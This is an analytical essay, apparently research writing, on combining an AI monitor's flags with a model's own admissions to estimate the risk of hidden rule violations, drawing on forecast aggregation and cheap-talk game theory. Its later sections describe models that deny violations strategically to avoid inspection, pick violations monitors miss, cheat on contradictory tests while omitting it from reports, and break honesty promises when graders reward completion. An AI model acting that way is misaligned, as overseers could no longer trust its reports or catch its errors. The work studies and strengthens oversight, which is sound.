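Here B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When both are 1, it leaves the average unchanged. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, choose w, α and β together to get the best logarithmic score on past cases. They simulated three calibrated forecasters who shared some information and each had some of their own. On new cases, the average scored −1.92, better than the best individual's −1.99, and the transformed average scored −1.89. (Higher is better.)

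The curve is less suitable for the company's four cases. With equal weights, α = 2 and β = 9, it gives 90% for a flag with an admission and 0.37% for a case with neither, both nearly right. But it gives 33% for a flag with a denial and 70% for an admission without a flag, although the risks are 14.8% and 20.5%. The averages for these two cases lie between those for the other two, so a smooth curve that climbs from under 1% to about 90% has to pass through high values. A fitted curve would spread the error over all four cases.

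Averaging has a good reputation in forecasting. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research in which equal weights often beat carefully fitted ones, which forecasters call the "forecast combination puzzle". Part of the explanation is that equal weights avoid the errors that come from estimating weights. But most of that research concerns forecasts of quantities, such as economic growth, where one forecast's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Averaging would similarly be sensible if the company ran the same monitor twice on the same transcript and got slightly different scores. But the monitor's score and the model's self-report may reflect different information, in which case their evidence should be added together rather than averaged.

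### What calibration leaves open

In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) show how much we can learn from two calibrated sources together. Two experts forecast rain over a period divided into three equal parts.

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Expert 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Actual frequency of rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

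The bottom row follows from calibration alone. Expert 1 gives 2/3 only in the last third, so it must rain on 2/3 of those days. Expert 2 gives 2/3 only in the first third, so it must rain on 2/3 of those days too. Expert 1 gives 1/3 in both the first and middle thirds, so the rain frequencies in those two parts must average 1/3. Since the frequency in the first third is 2/3, it must be 0 in the middle third.

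It therefore never rains when both experts put the chance at 1/3. Someone who prepares for rain whenever its probability exceeds 1/2 should prepare in the first and last thirds, but no rule based on one expert can identify exactly those two thirds. Averaging the forecasts gives 1/3 for the middle third, where the true chance is zero. Multiplying likelihood ratios gets closer but still gives 24%, because the experts' errors are not independent.

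Guo, Li and Mu stress that calibration usually leaves more than one answer possible. In the running example, the monitor's and the model's separate rates are consistent with a risk of 17% to 100% after a flag and an admission, and of zero to 0.65% in a silent case. To narrow these ranges, the company has to either assume something about how the sources overlap or audit tasks to find out.

### Rules that add up the evidence

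Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so most of the better rules work on that scale. Let b be the log-odds of the base rate, and let m and s be the log-odds of the recalibrated estimates from the monitor and the self-report. A general rule is

combined log-odds = b + u(m − b) + v(s − b)

Each bracket measures how far one source moves the estimate from the base rate, and u and v are the weights. If both weights are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule with independent errors. If both are 1/2, it is an average of log-odds, which gives 33% for a flag with an admission, about the same as averaging the probabilities. The main choice is whether the weights add up to more than 1. In an example from Gneiting and Ranjan, two forecasters each see a different half of the evidence, and the correct combination, on a scale similar to log-odds, gives each forecaster a weight above 1.

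A company with little audited data may prefer to fit a single number. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, use a formula with one parameter, which stretches the average log-odds of a group of forecasters. They report that having only one parameter makes it robust against overfitting. For a rare event, the stretching should start from the base rate:

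combined log-odds = b + a × [(m − b) + (s − b)]/2

With a = 2, the rule treats the two sources as independent. With a = 1, it is right if one source only repeats the other. At a = 1.5, the risk is 70% when the monitor flags a case and the model admits to it, and 0.59% when neither happens.

Logistic regression lets each source have its own weight and can also allow for overlap. Let F be 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 for an admission and 0 for a denial:

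combined log-odds = β₀ + β₁F + β₂A + β₃FA

With independent errors in the running example, β₀ is −5.5, β₁ is 3.8, β₂ is 4.2 and β₃ is zero. β₃ is the interaction term, which changes the estimate when a flag and an admission occur together. Suppose 70 of the 80 correct admissions fall on flagged tasks, instead of 56, and the results for good tasks stay the same. Then β₃ is 1.6, which multiplies the odds by five when both occur. The other weights change too, and the risk after an admission without a flag falls from 20.5% to 9.7%.

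The most direct method is a table of joint frequencies, which counts how many audited tasks with each combination of results were bad. For two yes-or-no sources, this gives the same answers as regression with an interaction, because both use four numbers to describe four cases. If the sources are graded, a table with ten bands of monitor scores and ten bands of reported probabilities has 100 cells, and most would contain no audited violations. A regression that uses m and s in place of F and A still needs only four numbers.

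| Rule | Numbers to fit, beyond each source's own rates | Audited bad tasks needed, roughly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the likelihood ratios | None | Enough to estimate each source's rates | Counts shared evidence twice |
| Stretch the average log-odds | One | A few dozen | Gives both sources the same weight |
| Regression without interaction | Three | Several dozen | Can't adjust for particular combinations |
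| Regression with interaction | Four | A hundred or more, with some in every case | The interaction is hard to estimate |
| Joint table for graded sources | One per cell | Many hundreds | Empty cells |

The thresholds are rough judgments. How the bad tasks are distributed among the cases matters as much as their total number. A random audit of 2,000 tasks would find about 40 bad ones, but it would include only about 23 tasks where the model admitted a violation and the monitor raised no flag, and five of those would be bad. The 95% confidence interval for the risk in that case would be about 7% to 44%.

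For two yes-or-no sources, the company can do better by auditing all 747 tasks with a flag or an admission. This shows how often violations occur in three of the four cases. The company can then audit a random sample of the tasks with neither and use the audit weights in any regression. A sample of 500 would contain about two violations on average, with a 14% chance of containing none.

Even after those 1,247 audits, the interaction's effect on the odds would be uncertain by a factor of about six in either direction, so the company could easily miss the fivefold effect in the example above. A reasonable compromise is a regression with a penalty that keeps the interaction near zero unless the audits clearly support another value.

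One objection to averaging log-odds is that, with more than two outcomes, the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Each expert assigns 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log-odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while averaging the probabilities gives each a third. The company avoids this problem as long as it estimates one yes-or-no event. If it wants separate risks for several mutually exclusive kinds of violation, it should estimate them together, with "no violation" as another outcome, so that they add up to 100%.

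### When the sources make the same mistakes

Overlap among bad tasks and overlap among good tasks have different effects. In the table, each source's own rates stay the same throughout.

| | Independent errors | Every correct admission falls on a flagged task | Half of the false admissions fall on flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, admission | 92% | 94% | 53% |
| Flag, denial | 14.8% | 11.0% | 16.0% |
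| No flag, admission | 20.5% | 0% | 33% |
| Silent case | 0.39% | 0.65% | 0.39% |
| Resolution | 0.0065 | 0.0078 | 0.0047 |

In the middle column, the model admits only violations that the monitor has already caught. The silent cases contain 60 violations instead of 36, and their risk is 0.65%, almost the same as for unflagged tasks with the monitor alone, so denials on unflagged tasks provide no reassurance. Resolution is still higher than with independent errors, because the admissions help the company tell real violations from false alarms among the flagged tasks. The improvement in the Brier score could therefore mislead a company that mainly wants to find hidden violations.

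The last column shows that the 92% figure depends heavily on the assumption that only about five good tasks get both a flag and an admission. If an ambiguous rule leads both sources to treat the same innocent actions as violations, that number could easily be 49, and the risk would be 53%.

There is some evidence that monitors miss the violations that models deny. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied false success, where an agent fails at a task but presents it as done. On a customer-service benchmark, none of the five judge models tested separated false from true success with an AUROC above 0.65, even with many different prompts. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. The judges also rated honest failures as more failure-like than false successes, so they were better at spotting failures the agent had already acknowledged.

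The judges' errors do not seem to come only from believing what the agent wrote. On another benchmark, AppWorld, agents signalled completion by writing to a database and left no closing message, but the judges still did badly. They treated long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign that the agent had finished the task. A purpose-built detector reached an AUROC of 0.953 on the same data, so a different kind of monitor might not make the same mistakes.

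The company most needs to know how often the model admits to violations that the monitor misses. Golchin and Wetter could not measure this rate, because they counted a case as bad only when GPT-5 had detected misbehaviour. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which agents learned to report their own scheming through a tool. This training reduced undetected scheming more than comparable external monitors did, which suggests that trained self-reports can reveal some violations that monitors miss.

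Adding more monitors is a poor substitute for a source that fails on different cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine of its language-model judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The usual measure of how many independent votes a panel is worth is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

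where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product information, found that 21 of them were worth about 2.6. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between families, so a company that adds a monitor should probably choose one from another developer. Neither study measured how a monitor's errors correlate with a self-report's, and the judges on each panel had the same kind of task, so the correlation could be quite different.

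### Score first, then read the report

A company can also create dependence by showing the monitor the model's report before it scores the task. Suppose the monitor switches to the model's answer in half the cases where they would disagree. It now flags 55% of bad tasks and 3% of good ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag rises from 14 to 18, so the monitor looks better when the company tests it alone. When the monitor flags a task and the model also admits a problem, multiplying by the admission's ratio of 40 gives a risk of 94%. The true risk is only 57%, because the monitor often flagged the task only because the model had admitted a problem. When there is neither a flag nor an admission, the formula gives a risk of 0.57%, but the true risk is 0.82%.

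Measuring the joint frequencies would correct these figures, but it wouldn't recover the monitor's independent judgments. Resolution would be 0.0044, compared with 0.0065 if the monitor had scored first.

Language-model judges are prone to this kind of influence. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate 20 texts on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a low, randomly chosen "prior score", which led seven of the eight models to give lower ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell the most, by 0.7 points, and it accepted the texts 22 percentage points less often. On a company's own classification data, a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of error corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgments into wrong ones. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the earlier information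 reduced the overall shift in ratings.

A false warning can also mislead a monitor that can investigate for itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but the one that had also received a false warning from an "expert" who had screened the work still gave the agent a failing grade.

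Hiding the other source's answer at the last moment may not be enough. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a system that looks for illegal cryptocurrency transactions. One model gathers evidence, and another judges it while also seeing a risk score from a separate detector. When the researchers made the score contradict clear evidence, the system's usual judge, Llama 3.1 8B, followed the score in 96% of calls. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in 16%.

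The researchers then hid the score from the judge, but the model gathering the evidence had already received it, and this had affected how it searched. They could still predict whether the score was high or low from features of the search, such as the number of wallets the model looked up, with an AUROC of 0.80. So if the company's monitor gathers its own evidence, the self-report has to stay hidden during that stage too.

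In a randomized experiment, Li (2026, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*) found no such effect from an agent's own message. Three judges assessed code patches from 21 agent configurations. They saw each patch alone, with the agent's final message, or with a message by the same agent about a different problem. The final message changed how often the judges accepted failed patches by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, and none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. This experiment is closer to the company's situation than the anchoring experiments, because the message came from the agent under review rather than another evaluator. The judges could also see the code, which may have influenced them more than the agent's description of it.

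A denial may therefore do less harm than another evaluator's score would. Having the monitor score before it reads the report is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and gives the company a judgment that the report can't have influenced. The company can save that score and then let the monitor read the report, which may point it to something it missed. The company should treat the monitor's second score as a combined estimate and not multiply it by the report's likelihood ratio, which would count the report twice. It should also question the model before telling it whether the monitor raised a flag, so that the monitor's result can't influence the model's answers.

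### Giving the monitor a confession

Barak and colleagues tested letting the monitor do the combining. They gave it a model's confession, either in addition to the model's written reasoning or instead of it, and measured how well the monitor detected various properties of the model's behaviour.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines g-mean² as the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate, the share of good cases that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that always flags or never flags scores zero. In the running example, the monitor scores 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.67 and the self-report scores 0.40 × 0.99 = 0.40, even though the self-report has the better Brier score. The measure ignores the base rate, so avoiding false alarms among thousands of good tasks raises the score only a little.

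In some of the tests, the monitor must judge whether a planted hint influenced the model's answer. Nobody can tell this for a single answer, since the model might have given the same one without the hint. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that the measure instead compares how often the model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint. If the rates are 60% with the hint and 20% without it, the hint accounts for at least 40 of the 60 percentage points. A useful monitor should therefore attribute at least two thirds of the hinted answers to the hint.

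In many cases, a monitor given confessions did worse than one given the written reasoning, but in some cases confessions improved the score. Barak and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the tests, which measure the influence of a hint or a bias, while confessions are supposed to report wrongdoing. A model that followed a hint to a correct answer may have met every requirement its confession has to cover, so the confession can leave out the hint and still be honest.

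Written reasoning isn't limited to a fixed list of topics, so it can reveal things nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues see confessions and written reasoning as complementary, partly because confessions still work for models that produce no written reasoning. They consider their comparison of the two a first attempt and expect reward hacking to be a fairer test.

The experiment also can't separate the value of a confession from the monitor's ability to use it. A monitor that uses evidence correctly can't do worse with more of it, so if adding a confession to the reasoning lowers the monitor's performance, the monitor is using the confession incorrectly. To measure the value of the confession itself, researchers would have to have the monitor score the reasoning without seeing the confession. They could then compare both the score and the confession with what the model actually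 did, and count how often the model confessed to violations that the monitor had missed.

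## What changes when the model reports strategically

The company treats an admission as a 45% risk because of what it found in past audits. That figure stays accurate only while the model keeps answering as it did then. A model that understates its risk out of habit will probably keep answering the same way, but a model that chooses its answers based on how the company uses them may not.

### A shift that stays and a shift that moves

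The model in the earlier example reports a risk of 35% when it should report 45%. If it does this out of habit, it will keep reporting 35% after the company learns to add ten points, so the correction will still work. This is a motivated report, meaning one that an incentive or habit has shifted but that still tracks the true risk closely enough for the company to correct it using past data.

Now suppose the model tends to give whichever report will lead the company to estimate 35%, taking into account that the company adds ten points. It then reports 25%. Once new audits show that tasks reported at 25% have a true risk of 45%, the company adds twenty points instead, and the model reports 15%. After four such corrections, every task with a true risk of 50% or less gets a report of zero, and the company can no longer tell these tasks apart. These reports are adversarial, meaning that the model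 chooses them to move the risk estimate in its favour, given how the company makes the estimate. More data does not help, because each correction changes what the next reports mean.

### The running example with a source that never admits

Suppose the company inspects every task with an estimated risk above 10%. It then inspects all flagged tasks, whatever the model answers, and any unflagged task where the model admits a violation. On a bad task, admitting the violation rather than denying it raises the chance of inspection from 70% to 100%. A model that acted only to avoid inspections would therefore never admit a violation.

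Suppose the company gradually replaces its model with a new version that reports strategically. The number of bad tasks, the monitor's rates and the answers on good tasks stay the same.

| Share of bad tasks from the version that never admits | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad tasks among the silent cases | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| True risk in a silent case | 0.39% | 0.52% | 0.65% |
| Risk in a silent case by the old table | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0.39% |
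| True risk after a flag and a denial | 14.8% | 18.8% | 22.4% |
| True risk after an admission without a flag | 20.5% | 11.4% | 0% |

In the last column, a silent case is two thirds riskier than the company believes. The company also wastes inspections on admissions, which now come only from good tasks.

The silent risk rises no higher than 0.65%, because a model that always denies violations leaves the company with only the monitor's evidence. That limit holds only if the monitor catches the new version's violations as often as before. If half the bad tasks came from a version that never admitted anything and chose violations the monitor always missed, the silent cases would include 118 bad tasks. The true risk would then be 1.26%, more than three times the figure in the old table.

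### Why free messages are coarse

The spiral of corrections need not end with a worthless report. Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send and the receiver can't verify it, and the classic analysis is by Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Their sender knows something that the receiver doesn't, and the two disagree somewhat about what the receiver should do with it. They looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour while the other's stayed the same. In every equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself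 was correct.)

In the standard example, all values are equally likely, and each side's loss is the squared distance between the receiver's estimate and that side's ideal estimate. Suppose the values are risks from 0% to 100%, the company is the receiver, and the model's ideal estimate is five percentage points below the true risk. The most informative equilibrium then has three messages.

| Message | True risk | Company's estimate |
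|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% to 53% | 27% |
| Medium | 53% to 87% | 70% |
| High | 87% to 100% | 93% |

A model with a true risk of 60% aims to have the company estimate 55%. Reporting "medium" leads to an estimate of 70%, and reporting "low" leads to 27%. "Medium" is closer to the model's target, so the model does best by reporting it, and it is also the correct interval. If the company also accepted "about 55%" as a message, the model would send that instead, and the company could no longer take the message to mean 55%. Coarse messages remain informative because reporting one level lower would reduce the estimate by more than the model aims for.

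Each interval is longer than the one above it by four times the bias, here 20 points. A larger bias therefore leaves room for fewer intervals. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the largest possible number for a bias b as

N = −1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up

That allows at most seven messages when the bias is one point, four at four points and two at twelve. At 25 points or more there is only one, so the model gives the same answer whatever happened and the company learns nothing from it. Even when more messages are possible, there is also an equilibrium in which the company ignores the reports and the model has no reason to make them informative.

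The longest interval covers the lowest risks, where nearly all the company's tasks fall because the base rate is 2%. The exact boundaries would differ for the company because its risks aren't spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

Cheap talk also assumes that the model incurs no penalty for a false report. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies a case between cheap talk and messages that must be true, in which the sender can lie but incurs a penalty for doing so. How much the sender deceives then depends on the size of the penalty. Honesty training might create a similar penalty if it makes the model tend to avoid false statements even when they would benefit it.

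### When the company has its own evidence

*Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2009) shows that a monitor can make a strategic model less honest. The paper's setup has two possible states and two possible actions. The sender and the receiver each have imperfect evidence about the state, with independent errors. Both want the action that fits the state, but each also has a slight preference for one of the actions.

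Suppose half of all tasks are bad and the model judges its own conduct correctly 90% of the time. The company wants to inspect when the risk is above 45%, while the model favours an inspection only above 55%. Without a monitor, the model reports honestly. When it believes it broke the rule, the risk is 90%, and both sides favour an inspection. The company makes the right decision in 90% of tasks.

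Then the company adds a monitor that is right 89% of the time, which is accurate enough that the company inspects every flagged task, even if the model denies a violation. The model's answer now matters only when there is no flag. If the model believes it broke the rule but the monitor raises no flag, the two pieces of evidence nearly cancel, and the risk is about 53%. The company would inspect at that risk, and the model prefers that it didn't, so the model denies the violation. The company expects this, so it ignores denials and relies on the monitor. It is now right in 89% of tasks instead of 90%.

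In this example, honest reporting breaks down once the monitor's accuracy exceeds 88%. The closer the monitor's accuracy gets to the model's, the smaller the difference in preferences needed to cause this breakdown. When the two are equally accurate, any difference in preferences stops communication. Ishida and Shimizu compare the informed receiver to a gatekeeper. Because the monitor catches the worst cases anyway, a false denial is less likely to lead to a result that even the model would regret.

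The company in the running example is far from this point, because its monitor misses 30% of violations and a model that remembers what it did should have much better information than the monitor. Ishida and Shimizu's result also depends on the action being yes-or-no. They note that when the receiver has a continuous range of actions, honest reporting is always possible if preferences are close enough. Their result therefore applies more to a single decision to inspect than to a graded risk estimate.

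*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) studies the graded case. The sender knows the truth exactly, and the receiver has a noisy but unbiased signal of it. The other assumptions are the same as in the standard example above. The receiver's signal changes the sender's incentives in two ways.

The information effect makes vague reports more attractive. A monitor pulls the company's estimate towards the truth, so a model that understates its risk is less likely to end up with an estimate below its target. The risk effect gives a model that is averse to uncertainty about the estimate a reason to be more precise. The company relies more on the monitor when the report is vague, and the model can't predict exactly what the monitor will show. With squared losses, the information effect is stronger. Communication then stops at some bias below the usual limit of 25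 points for every signal, and a sufficiently accurate signal stops communication at any given bias.

One of Moreno de Barreda's examples, reversed to fit a model that wants a low estimate, has three equally likely risks: 0%, 50% and 100%. The model wants the company's estimate to be 33 percentage points below the truth, so when the risk is 100%, it wants the company to believe 67%. Without a monitor, the company estimates 25% if the model denies the risk and 100% if it admits it. Since 100% is closer to 67%, the model admits the risk. With a monitor that is right 70% of the time, the estimate after a denial is 50% or 35%, depending on the monitor's result. Both are closer to 67% than 100% is, so the model denies the risk. Adding the monitor therefore raises the company's average squared error from 0.042 to 0.071.

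The model is worse off too. The company's estimates are right on average in both situations, so the model's expected loss equals the company's plus a constant, the square of the bias. Both would do better if the company could credibly promise not to look at the monitor. But such a promise would not be credible, because looking always helps the company once it has received a report.

The damage can be much smaller. With a bias of five points and a monitor whose errors have a standard deviation of 30 points, the model's less informative reports add 0.0054 to the company's squared error, while the monitor's evidence reduces it by 0.0051. With the same bias, the monitor is worth having once that standard deviation is below about 17 points. A sender that strongly dislikes uncertainty may even reveal slightly more when the receiver has a signal, because the risk effect is then stronger.

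A similar loss is possible in the running example, where the self-report alone has slightly more resolution than the monitor alone. If adding the monitor led the model to stop admitting anything, the company would lose the better source and be left with the worse one. However, this can happen only if the model was already giving useful reports. Moreno de Barreda points out that when interests differ so much that the sender would reveal nothing anyway, the receiver's own signal always helps. The argument against monitoring is therefore weakest for models whose interests differ most from the company's, which are also the models that most need monitoring.

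These games also last one round, whereas the company will question the same model thousands of times and audit some of its answers. Moreno de Barreda cites work by Olszewski in which the sender cares about seeming honest. The receiver checks the sender's reports against its own information, which makes the sender more truthful. A monitor could have the same effect on the model if denials that the monitor contradicted had consequences for the model beyond the task in question.

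### A detector of lies

The results so far assume that the sender's and receiver's interests conflict only in part. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) assumes that they conflict completely. The receiver must guess which of two states is true, and the sender gains whenever the guess is wrong. The receiver also has a detector that sometimes raises an alarm when the sender's message is false.

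No equilibrium is fully honest. If the receiver could count on the truth, the sender would do better by lying. But constant lying doesn't work either, because the receiver would simply believe the reverse. When neither state is too rare, the sender mixes true and false messages in proportions that depend on the detector. Let t be the share of lies that the detector catches and f the share of true messages that set it off. If the two kinds of wrong guess cost the receiver the same, the share of true messages is

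t / (t + f) when false alarms are more common than misses

(1 − t) / [(1 − t) + (1 − f)] when misses are more common

A detector that catches 90% of lies with a 30% false-alarm rate leads to true messages 75% of the time. One that catches 70% of lies with a 10% false-alarm rate leads to true messages 25% of the time, although the gap between the two rates is 60 percentage points in both cases. Pawlick and colleagues conclude that detectors that catch more lies encourage more honesty than detectors that raise fewer false alarms.

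More honesty doesn't necessarily mean more information. A receiver who knows that three messages in four are false can reverse every message and learn as much as if three in four were true. The two detectors in the example are equally useful to the receiver, and in the numerical experiments the receiver did best with a detector that had equal rates of misses and false alarms. The company would still have good reason to prefer the honest pattern, because reversing the answers would badly mislead it if the pattern changed without its knowledge.

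Unlike a lie detector, the company's monitor scores the model's conduct rather than the truth of its report. When the model honestly admits to misconduct, the monitor should flag the task but a lie detector should not. When the model denies all misconduct, both should flag the same tasks, because the model lies about every bad one.

When violations are rare enough, the receiver in this game does best to ignore both the message and the alarm. If the model denies everything, a flagged case has a 22% chance of being a violation. Inspecting it makes sense only if a missed violation costs the company more than 3.5 times as much as a needless inspection. If it costs less, the company shouldn't act on flags, and neither the monitor nor the report gives the model any reason to be honest.

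A training experiment produced a pattern like the one in the theory. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained language models with a scheme that rewarded undetected lies more than the truth and penalised detected ones. When the detector caught a large enough share of lies, the models became honest. When it missed too many, models trained by trying out their own answers mostly lied in ways the detector missed. Models trained on a fixed set of answers stayed mostly honest. The models were small, and the detector influenced their training instead of checking finished work, so the experiment supports the general idea but not the formulas.

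### Do models report strategically?

Game theory assumes that the sender knows what it wants, predicts how the receiver will respond and chooses the best message, but a trained model may do none of this. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this by having eight language models play the sender in the standard cheap-talk game. Each model received the true value, its own bias and the payoff rule, and then sent one message.

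The models stated the true value plus their bias rather than sending coarse messages. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they sent were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows the pattern can subtract the bias and recover the true value. With a bias of 0.12, the messages carried about 82% of the information about the true value, compared with 18% in the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Like the models, people in laboratory versions of this game reveal more than the theory predicts, but they reveal less as interests diverge.

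These reports are motivated rather than adversarial, because they vary with the model's stated interest but not with how likely the receiver is to correct for it. Adding the bias is the best strategy only if the receiver takes the number literally. The company could remove this shift by recalibrating, as long as the model's interest stayed the same from task to task.

Lack of ability does not explain the result for every model. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning never did. But coarse messages would not have improved the models' scores, because the researchers scored them against a receiver that had already learned to correct for their bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results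 do not show what the models would do in settings that reward vagueness.

Other evidence also points to habit. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically behave, not how they would ideally behave. In 96.4% of the answers, they picked "explicit admission" as their usual way of correcting a mistake, but the researchers saw it in only 22.9% of cases when the models did real tasks. All 14 models gave much the same flattering description, which looks more like a shared idea of a good assistant than a separate calculation by each one. Blandfort and Pawar likewise found that most of the understatement disappeared when they asked about a generic AI assistant instead of the model itself.

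*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) varied the consequences of a report more directly by telling some AI agents to expect an auditor. The agents worked in teams with a peer that cheated. Of those told to expect an auditor, 31.0% mentioned the cheating in their final report, compared with 29.0% of the others, a difference too small to rule out chance. Reporting rates varied far more by model. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet reported the peer in about 87% to 97% of cases, and the other models in 0% to 20%. However, these agents were reporting a peer's conduct, and a model may be less willing to report its own.

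Golchin and Wetter's results are harder to interpret. Nearly all the severity ratings were "low", as they would be in a cheap-talk equilibrium with a single message. But the ratings are pooled across all the instructions, including those that rewarded reporting, so a fixed habit of understating severity would explain them equally well. However, the models' reluctance to report to senior reviewers suggests that the expected reader made some difference.

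When a model's report omits a problem identified in its reasoning, the cause is also ambiguous. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave coding agents tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Three of the five models in the main experiment cheated in most episodes. They identified the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. The omissions could be deliberate concealment or a habit of ending tasks with a cheerful summary.

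The strongest evidence of calculation comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and the other's described a grader that rewarded honesty. In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor. For a late version of o3, the copy that had learned the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

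The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. In the same study, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average effect of beliefs about the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. If this carries over to self-reports, the models most likely to break rules may also be those whose reports depend most on who is judging them.

Training can also lead a model to report strategically without calculating the effect of each report. If developers reward the model whenever the company's risk estimate comes out low, they reinforce whatever answers lower the estimate, and giving those answers becomes a habit. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents that learned the cheap-talk game by trial and error tended to convey less information as their bias grew. Recalibration works on such a habit until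 the next round of training changes the model. However, a model that does calculate can change its reports as soon as it learns that the company has changed its rule.

### Telling habit from calculation

To find out whether a model reports strategically or out of habit, someone has to change what it believes about how its reports are used and see whether the reports change too. Past reports and audits aren't enough, because a habit and a strategy can produce the same answers as long as the company's rule stays the same.

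The method of Højmark and colleagues could be adapted to test whether a model's admissions reflect habit or calculation. One copy of the model would learn that people reject its work when it admits violations, and another would learn that admissions have no effect. Both would do tasks on which violations are common and easy to verify, then answer the usual question. A large gap between their admission rates would suggest calculation, while similar rates would suggest habit. With 200 known violations per copy, the gap between admission rates of 40% and 30% would be about twice its standard error, so the test could easily miss smaller effects.

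A capable model may disbelieve a claim stated in the prompt or recognise a test. Training the belief into the model reduces this problem but does not remove it. Højmark and colleagues show that GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that the user would prefer. A model that did the same with self-reports would appear to be honest by habit.

A test that varies the monitor would address the company's concern more directly. A strategic model has most reason to admit what the monitor will catch anyway and to deny the rest. The company could assign tasks at random to two monitors that miss different kinds of violations, and tell the model truthfully which one is in use. If the model's admissions shift towards the violations the current monitor can detect, the model is taking the monitor into account. Finding that admissions and flags fall on the same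 tasks wouldn't be enough to show this, because some violations are easier for both the model and the monitor to notice.

The company could also make admission the better choice for the model, for example by letting it redo any task on which it admits a violation. A model that denies violations strategically should then admit more of them, while one that denies them out of habit should keep doing so. The model's written reasoning can help identify strategic reporting when it mentions the reviewer or the consequences of an answer, but the absence of such mentions is little evidence that the model isn't reporting strategically.

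Any result applies only to the version of the model tested. The effect of the grader's supposed preferences grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions of o3, even though both came from the same training run.

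## How much weight to give a report that can be manipulated

A company that can't rule out strategic reporting still has to decide how much the model's answers should affect its risk estimate. The more the estimate depends on those answers, the more the model can gain by distorting them. Relying heavily on the reports therefore makes them less accurate, but ignoring them loses any information they would have provided.

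### Reports get worse as they gain weight

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this trade-off for decision-makers such as search engines, which rank websites partly by text that the sites' owners can rewrite. The decision-maker wants to estimate a true quantity η from a report x. The estimate is the report multiplied by a weight w, plus a constant. The owners know the rule and want a high estimate, so they send

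x = η + m × w × γ

Here m is how much is at stake for everyone, or how easy manipulation is, and γ is how able or willing a particular owner is to manipulate. When w is zero, nobody gains by manipulating, so the report equals the truth. A model that understates its risk lowers the report instead of raising it, which changes the sign of γ but not the argument.

Manipulation makes reports less informative because γ varies. The decision-maker could subtract a shift that was the same in every report, but when γ varies, a high report can come from a high true value or from heavy manipulation, and no correction can separate the two.

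Frankel and Kartik split the average squared error into two parts:

average (estimate − η)² = average (best estimate from x − η)² + average (estimate − best estimate from x)²

The "best estimate" comes from a straight-line regression of the true values on the reports. The first part is due to lost information and remains however well the decision-maker uses the reports. The second is due to misuse of the information the reports still contain.

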